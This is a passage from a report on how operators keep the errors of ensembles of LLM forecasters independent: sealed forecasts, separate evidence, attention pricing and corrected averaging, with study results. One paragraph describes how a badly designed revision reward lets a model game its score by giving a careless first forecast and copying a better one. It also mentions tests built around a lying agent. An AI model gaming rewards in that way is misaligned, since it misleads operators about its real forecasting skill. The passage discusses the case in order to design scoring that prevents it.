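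The copies in that experiment diverged without any reward for doing so. A test of reward schemes for forecasters would therefore need a comparison group of models trained separately, each on its own Brier score. Otherwise, researchers could credit a team reward or a diversity bonus with differences that separate training would have produced anyway.

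## Sealed forecasts, separate evidence and limits on influence

An operator can also keep the models' errors independent without changing what it pays. It can hide the models' forecasts from each other, give them different documents, limit how much each one influences the others, or correct the average forecast afterwards. These measures require few resources and most work from the first question, so a reward scheme is worth having only if it provides a benefit beyond theirs.

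### Sealed first forecasts

With sealed forecasts, each model commits to a probability before it sees the other models' forecasts. The operator scores these first forecasts and averages them. It can then reveal them and let the models revise, but it keeps and scores the revisions separately. Once the outcomes are known, it can check whether the average of the first forecasts or the average of the revisions was more accurate.

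The first forecast and its revision need separate scores. Suppose an operator rewards a model for the score of its first forecast, plus the change in score when it revises. The first score is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the revision. The model could give a careless first answer and copy a better one later without reducing its total reward. If each forecast earns its own Brier score, the model does best by giving its honest estimate both times.

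Sealing works only if the models have no other way to see the forecasts. An operator who writes the prompts can leave the forecasts out, but a model with web search may still find a market price. If the forecasters belong to different companies, they can each publish a code computed from their forecast and reveal the forecast later, so that nobody can copy it or change it in between. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), mentions Foresight Arena, a proposed benchmark that uses this design but has no results yet.

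The benefit of sealing forecasts depends on why their errors are correlated. In the earlier sequence of honest earnings forecasts, ten forecasters who saw each other's reports were equivalent to 5.9 independent ones, and sealing would raise that number to ten. Sealing would also prevent the herding that Hashemi and colleagues found in all 13 language models they tested once the models could see others' choices. But it would not remove correlation caused by shared training or shared evidence. Begin and colleagues' copies of Llama had an error correlation of 0.70 when they could see a market price and 0.59 when they answered alone. For ten copies, the lower correlation raises the effective number of forecasters only from 1.4 to 1.6.

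The longest test of sealing comes from Estimize, the earnings website. After the experiments described earlier, it began hiding other people's forecasts from every user in November 2015. Da and Huang compared the following four quarters with earlier ones for the same companies. The share of announcements on which the site's average beat the Wall Street consensus rose from 56.7% to 64.1%. The gain was about nine percentage points for announcements with ten or fewer forecasts, which is encouraging for small ensembles. For those with more than 30, it was about four points and no longer clearly significant. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the site or on Wall Street, but the result is consistent with the randomized experiments.

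Sealing also has a drawback. A model that can't see what the others have read has no reason to look for different sources, as in the earlier two-source example.

### Giving each model different evidence

An operator who has already collected the documents can decide which model reads what. In their survey, Xu and colleagues report that giving agents different evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantive revisions than giving them all the same evidence. They cite a study by Li and colleagues, which supports the claim less firmly than they suggest.

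The study used 375 yes/no questions from Polymarket, with up to 30 short extracts from web pages for each. A keyword formula ranked the extracts by relevance. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all received the more relevant half, and the researchers distributed the rest so that each copy had some that the others lacked. The copies forecast, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. To combine the forecasts, the researchers averaged their log odds, giving more weight to those further from 0.5.

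| Set-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One copy, no documents | 0.201 |
| One copy, all documents | 0.216 |
| Separate evidence, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Separate evidence, discussion | 0.178 |
| Same evidence for all, discussion | 0.193 |
| Separate evidence, discussion, simple average | 0.196 |
| Same evidence for all, discussion, simple average | 0.202 |

Separate evidence improved the score by 0.015 with the weighted combination but by only 0.006 with a simple average. Even the larger gain is uncertain. The separate-evidence version averaged 0.189 over Li and colleagues' three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the 0.178 in the table looks like a lucky run. The first row is also a problem for the study, because a single copy with no documents did better than three copies that each read a share of the documents and didn't communicate.

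The results on herding are mixed too. Before discussion, the copies' forecasts had 1.7 times as much variance with separate evidence as with the same evidence. Discussion then reduced the variance by 73% with separate evidence, compared with 90% to 92% when every copy had every document. However, discussion also reduced the variance by 90% to 92% when the researchers divided the documents at random, even though each copy still had some documents to itself.

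Li and colleagues suggest that a copy resists the group when its private evidence seems strong. But their ranked division put the most relevant documents in the shared half. A random division would have left more of those documents private, so by this argument the copies should have converged less under it. It is therefore unclear why the ranked division preserved more disagreement.

Copies sometimes converge because they learn a relevant fact, which is a substantive revision rather than herding. One question was whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of the cryptocurrency Monad. Two copies had read about a record-breaking sale and forecast 0.97 and 0.93. The third had found a page from the exchange Coinbase that listed commitments of $276 million, and it forecast 0.01. After reading its reasons, the other two also moved to 0.01, which was right.

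The examples also show a weakness in the test. For a similar question about another sale, one document showed that the market had already resolved to "no". On such questions, the copies were looking up an answer rather than forecasting, and private documents are especially useful when one contains the answer.

Li and colleagues also calculate how far separate evidence should lower the error correlation. If shared and private documents contribute equally to each copy's error, and the errors from private documents are independent, the correlation is 0.5, which would make three copies worth 1.5 independent forecasters. The calculation leaves out errors that copies share because of their training, and the study doesn't report the actual correlation.

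Even so, assigning evidence is much more direct than rewarding disagreement. In the two-source example, the operator can give the second model the weaker source instead of looking for a bonus large enough to make the model choose it.

### Limiting how much one model influences the rest

When models do read each other, the damage depends partly on whom they read. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which a program decides which messages enter each agent's prompt. The paper calls this setting "attention", but it is different from the attention mechanism inside a language model.

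The program scores each possible source by how much the reader is exposed to it and how central it is in the network. It raises the scores to the power 1/β, scales the results into weights that add up to 1, and shows the reader the top sources until their combined weight reaches 90%. Suppose a reader's scores for three sources are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the first source has over 99% of the weight, so the reader sees only its message. With β = 10, the weights are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the reader sees all three messages.

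If the group's final answer is a weighted average of its members' first answers, with weights qᵢ, and the errors in those first answers are independent with equal variance, then

effective number of forecasters = 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + … + q_N²)

This formula measures what a group loses when a few members count for too much, whereas the earlier one measured the loss from correlated errors. With equal weights, the effective number of agents is N. If attention is narrow, everyone reads mainly one central agent, and that agent reads mainly one other, then after enough rounds the answer depends almost entirely on those two agents' first answers. The effective number is then close to 2. Liu and colleagues prove that under these conditions it can't exceed 8 once attention is narrow enough, however many agents join.

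Wide attention raises the effective number of agents, but it reaches the full N only if connections run both ways and every agent has the same number of them. In a calculation for 12 agents in a network with a few well-connected members, widening attention raised the effective number from 3.0 to 9.8.

Their remedy is to give each source a divisor, which starts at 1. In each round, the program divides the source's weights by its divisor and rescales the weights. It then multiplies the divisor by the total attention the source received. If three readers each give source A a weight of 0.8 and sources B and C 0.1 each, A receives 2.4 in total and B and C receive 0.3 each. Dividing by these new divisors gives 0.8/2.4 and 0.1/0.3, so each source now has a weight of one third. Equalizing the totals generally takes several rounds. Once every source receives the same total attention, all the first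 answers count equally and the effective number is N.

This price governs attention to a source rather than rewarding its accuracy. Nobody pays it, and it does not depend on the outcome. It rises when many agents read the source, whether the source is right or wrong. Limiting popular sources in this way loses little accuracy when popularity is unrelated to skill, as on Estimize, where Da and Huang found that the most-viewed users were no more accurate than others, although later forecasts followed theirs. If the most-read source is the best, equal influence wastes some of its accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a version that gives better sources more influence, but the operator must know how accurate each one is.

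The researchers tested the penalty mainly with copies of a small Qwen model. In HiddenBench, each agent holds some of the clues to a puzzle, and they made the central agent insist on a wrong answer. In Werewolf, the central agent is a liar whom the others have to identify. The debate test has no private clues. The table shows how often groups were right.

| Test | Narrow attention | Narrow, with price | Wide attention |
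|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 agents | 8% | 67% | 73% |
| HiddenBench, 24 agents | 5% | 62% | 77% |
| HiddenBench, Llama instead of Qwen | 2% | 38% | 27% |
| Werewolf, 6 agents | 0% | 55% | 87% |
| Werewolf, 16 agents | 0% | 24% | 59% |
| Debate, 8 agents | 30% | 33% | 37% |

The price recovered most of the loss in HiddenBench at both group sizes. It recovered less in the larger Werewolf groups, and only 18% there when the program updated prices once per round instead of repeating the update until prices settled. But groups of 16 with narrow attention got only 16% right even when the werewolf didn't mislead anyone, so their main problem was missing clues rather than the werewolf's lies.

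In most of these tests, agents did better when they saw nearly everyone's messages than when they saw only a few with the price applied. Applying the price when agents saw nearly all messages lowered accuracy from 73% to 60% in HiddenBench with eight agents and from 87% to 48% in Werewolf with six. An operator with ten models can easily fit the other nine forecasts and their reasons into each model's prompt, so the price is more relevant to groups of hundreds.

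For numerical forecasts, it is even simpler to average the sealed forecasts without any discussion. This gives every first answer equal weight, which is the best the price can achieve there. The price can add something only when members have to combine facts, as in the puzzles. Like sealing, it doesn't remove errors that the first answers share.

### Correcting the average afterwards

The remaining measure changes only how the operator combines the models' forecasts. As described earlier, Palley and Soll use each forecaster's prediction of the others' average to remove some of the excess weight on common evidence. How much to remove depends on which forecasters have private evidence.

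In the earlier example, every forecaster had a private signal. Suppose instead that only half of a large group has one. The common signal is 0.40, the private signals average 0.60, and forecasters with both signals give them equal weight. The informed half then reports 0.50 on average and the rest report 0.40, so the group's average is 0.45.

The uninformed forecasters expect the others to average 0.40. An informed one with a private signal of 0.60 now believes the truth is around 0.50. It therefore expects other informed forecasters to report 0.45 and the rest 0.40, an average of 0.425. Over the whole group, the predictions average 0.4125, which is 0.0375 below the actual average. The operator adds some multiple of this gap:

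| Multiple of the gap | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 (simple average) | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.75 |

The right multiple is 1/(pw), where p is the share of forecasters with private evidence and w is the weight they put on it. Here it is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, which recovers 0.60. An operator who underestimated p or w would overshoot, so Rilling recommends stopping at 2 when p and w are unknown. In hindsight, 2 was too low for nine of twelve sets of human judgments, and the best multiple was above 5 for six of them.

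How much adding the gap helps also depends on whether forecasters hold different private evidence. In coin-flip experiments that Rilling reanalysed, adding twice the gap cut the typical error from 12.8 to 9.4 percentage points when informed people had each seen different flips, but only from 9.3 to 8.5 when they had all seen the same extra flips. Copies of one model that share knowledge the rest of the ensemble lacks would resemble the second case. Palley, in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, develops a separate correction for each of three such patterns of evidence, but an operator has to know which one applies. Palley and Soll found that adding the gap once helped most when the true chance of heads was near 0.5 and less when it was near 0 or 1, where many forecasting questions lie.

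Later methods have improved on the idea only slightly, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). For language models, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the models' votes and information about how their answers relate to one another. In one set of tests with groups of four models, its best methods were more accurate than a majority vote by about one to three percentage points.

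Corrections of this kind cannot detect an error that all the models share and none has identified. If ten models all forecast a probability 0.1 too high and each predicts that the others will give the same forecast, the gap between actual and predicted forecasts is zero, so the correction leaves the average unchanged.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | Control over the models | Known outcomes | Knowledge of who has which evidence |
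|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first forecasts | Keep the forecasts hidden | Not needed | Not needed |
| Separate evidence | Choose what each model reads | Not needed | The operator creates it |
| Price on attention | Choose which messages each model reads | Not needed | Not needed |
| Correcting the average | Keep forecasts sealed and ask a second question | Not needed | Needed for the full correction |
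| Rewards when models answer | Little, but the models must respond to the reward | Needed | Needed for some, such as Mann's discount |
| Rewards used in training | Update the models' weights | Usually needed, for many questions | Usually not needed |

The clearest advantage over rewards is speed, shown in the middle column. With a team reward, it can take thousands of resolved questions to tell which of two reports was better, but hiding nine forecasts from the tenth model takes effect immediately.

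Rewards matter more when the operator can't control what forecasters read. Numerai publishes its combined predictions and doesn't run its participants' models, so it can't seal forecasts or assign separate evidence, and can only make copying unprofitable. Rewards are also the only measure in the table that can change what a model learns in training, though mixing model families can reduce the overlap in what models have learned without retraining them.
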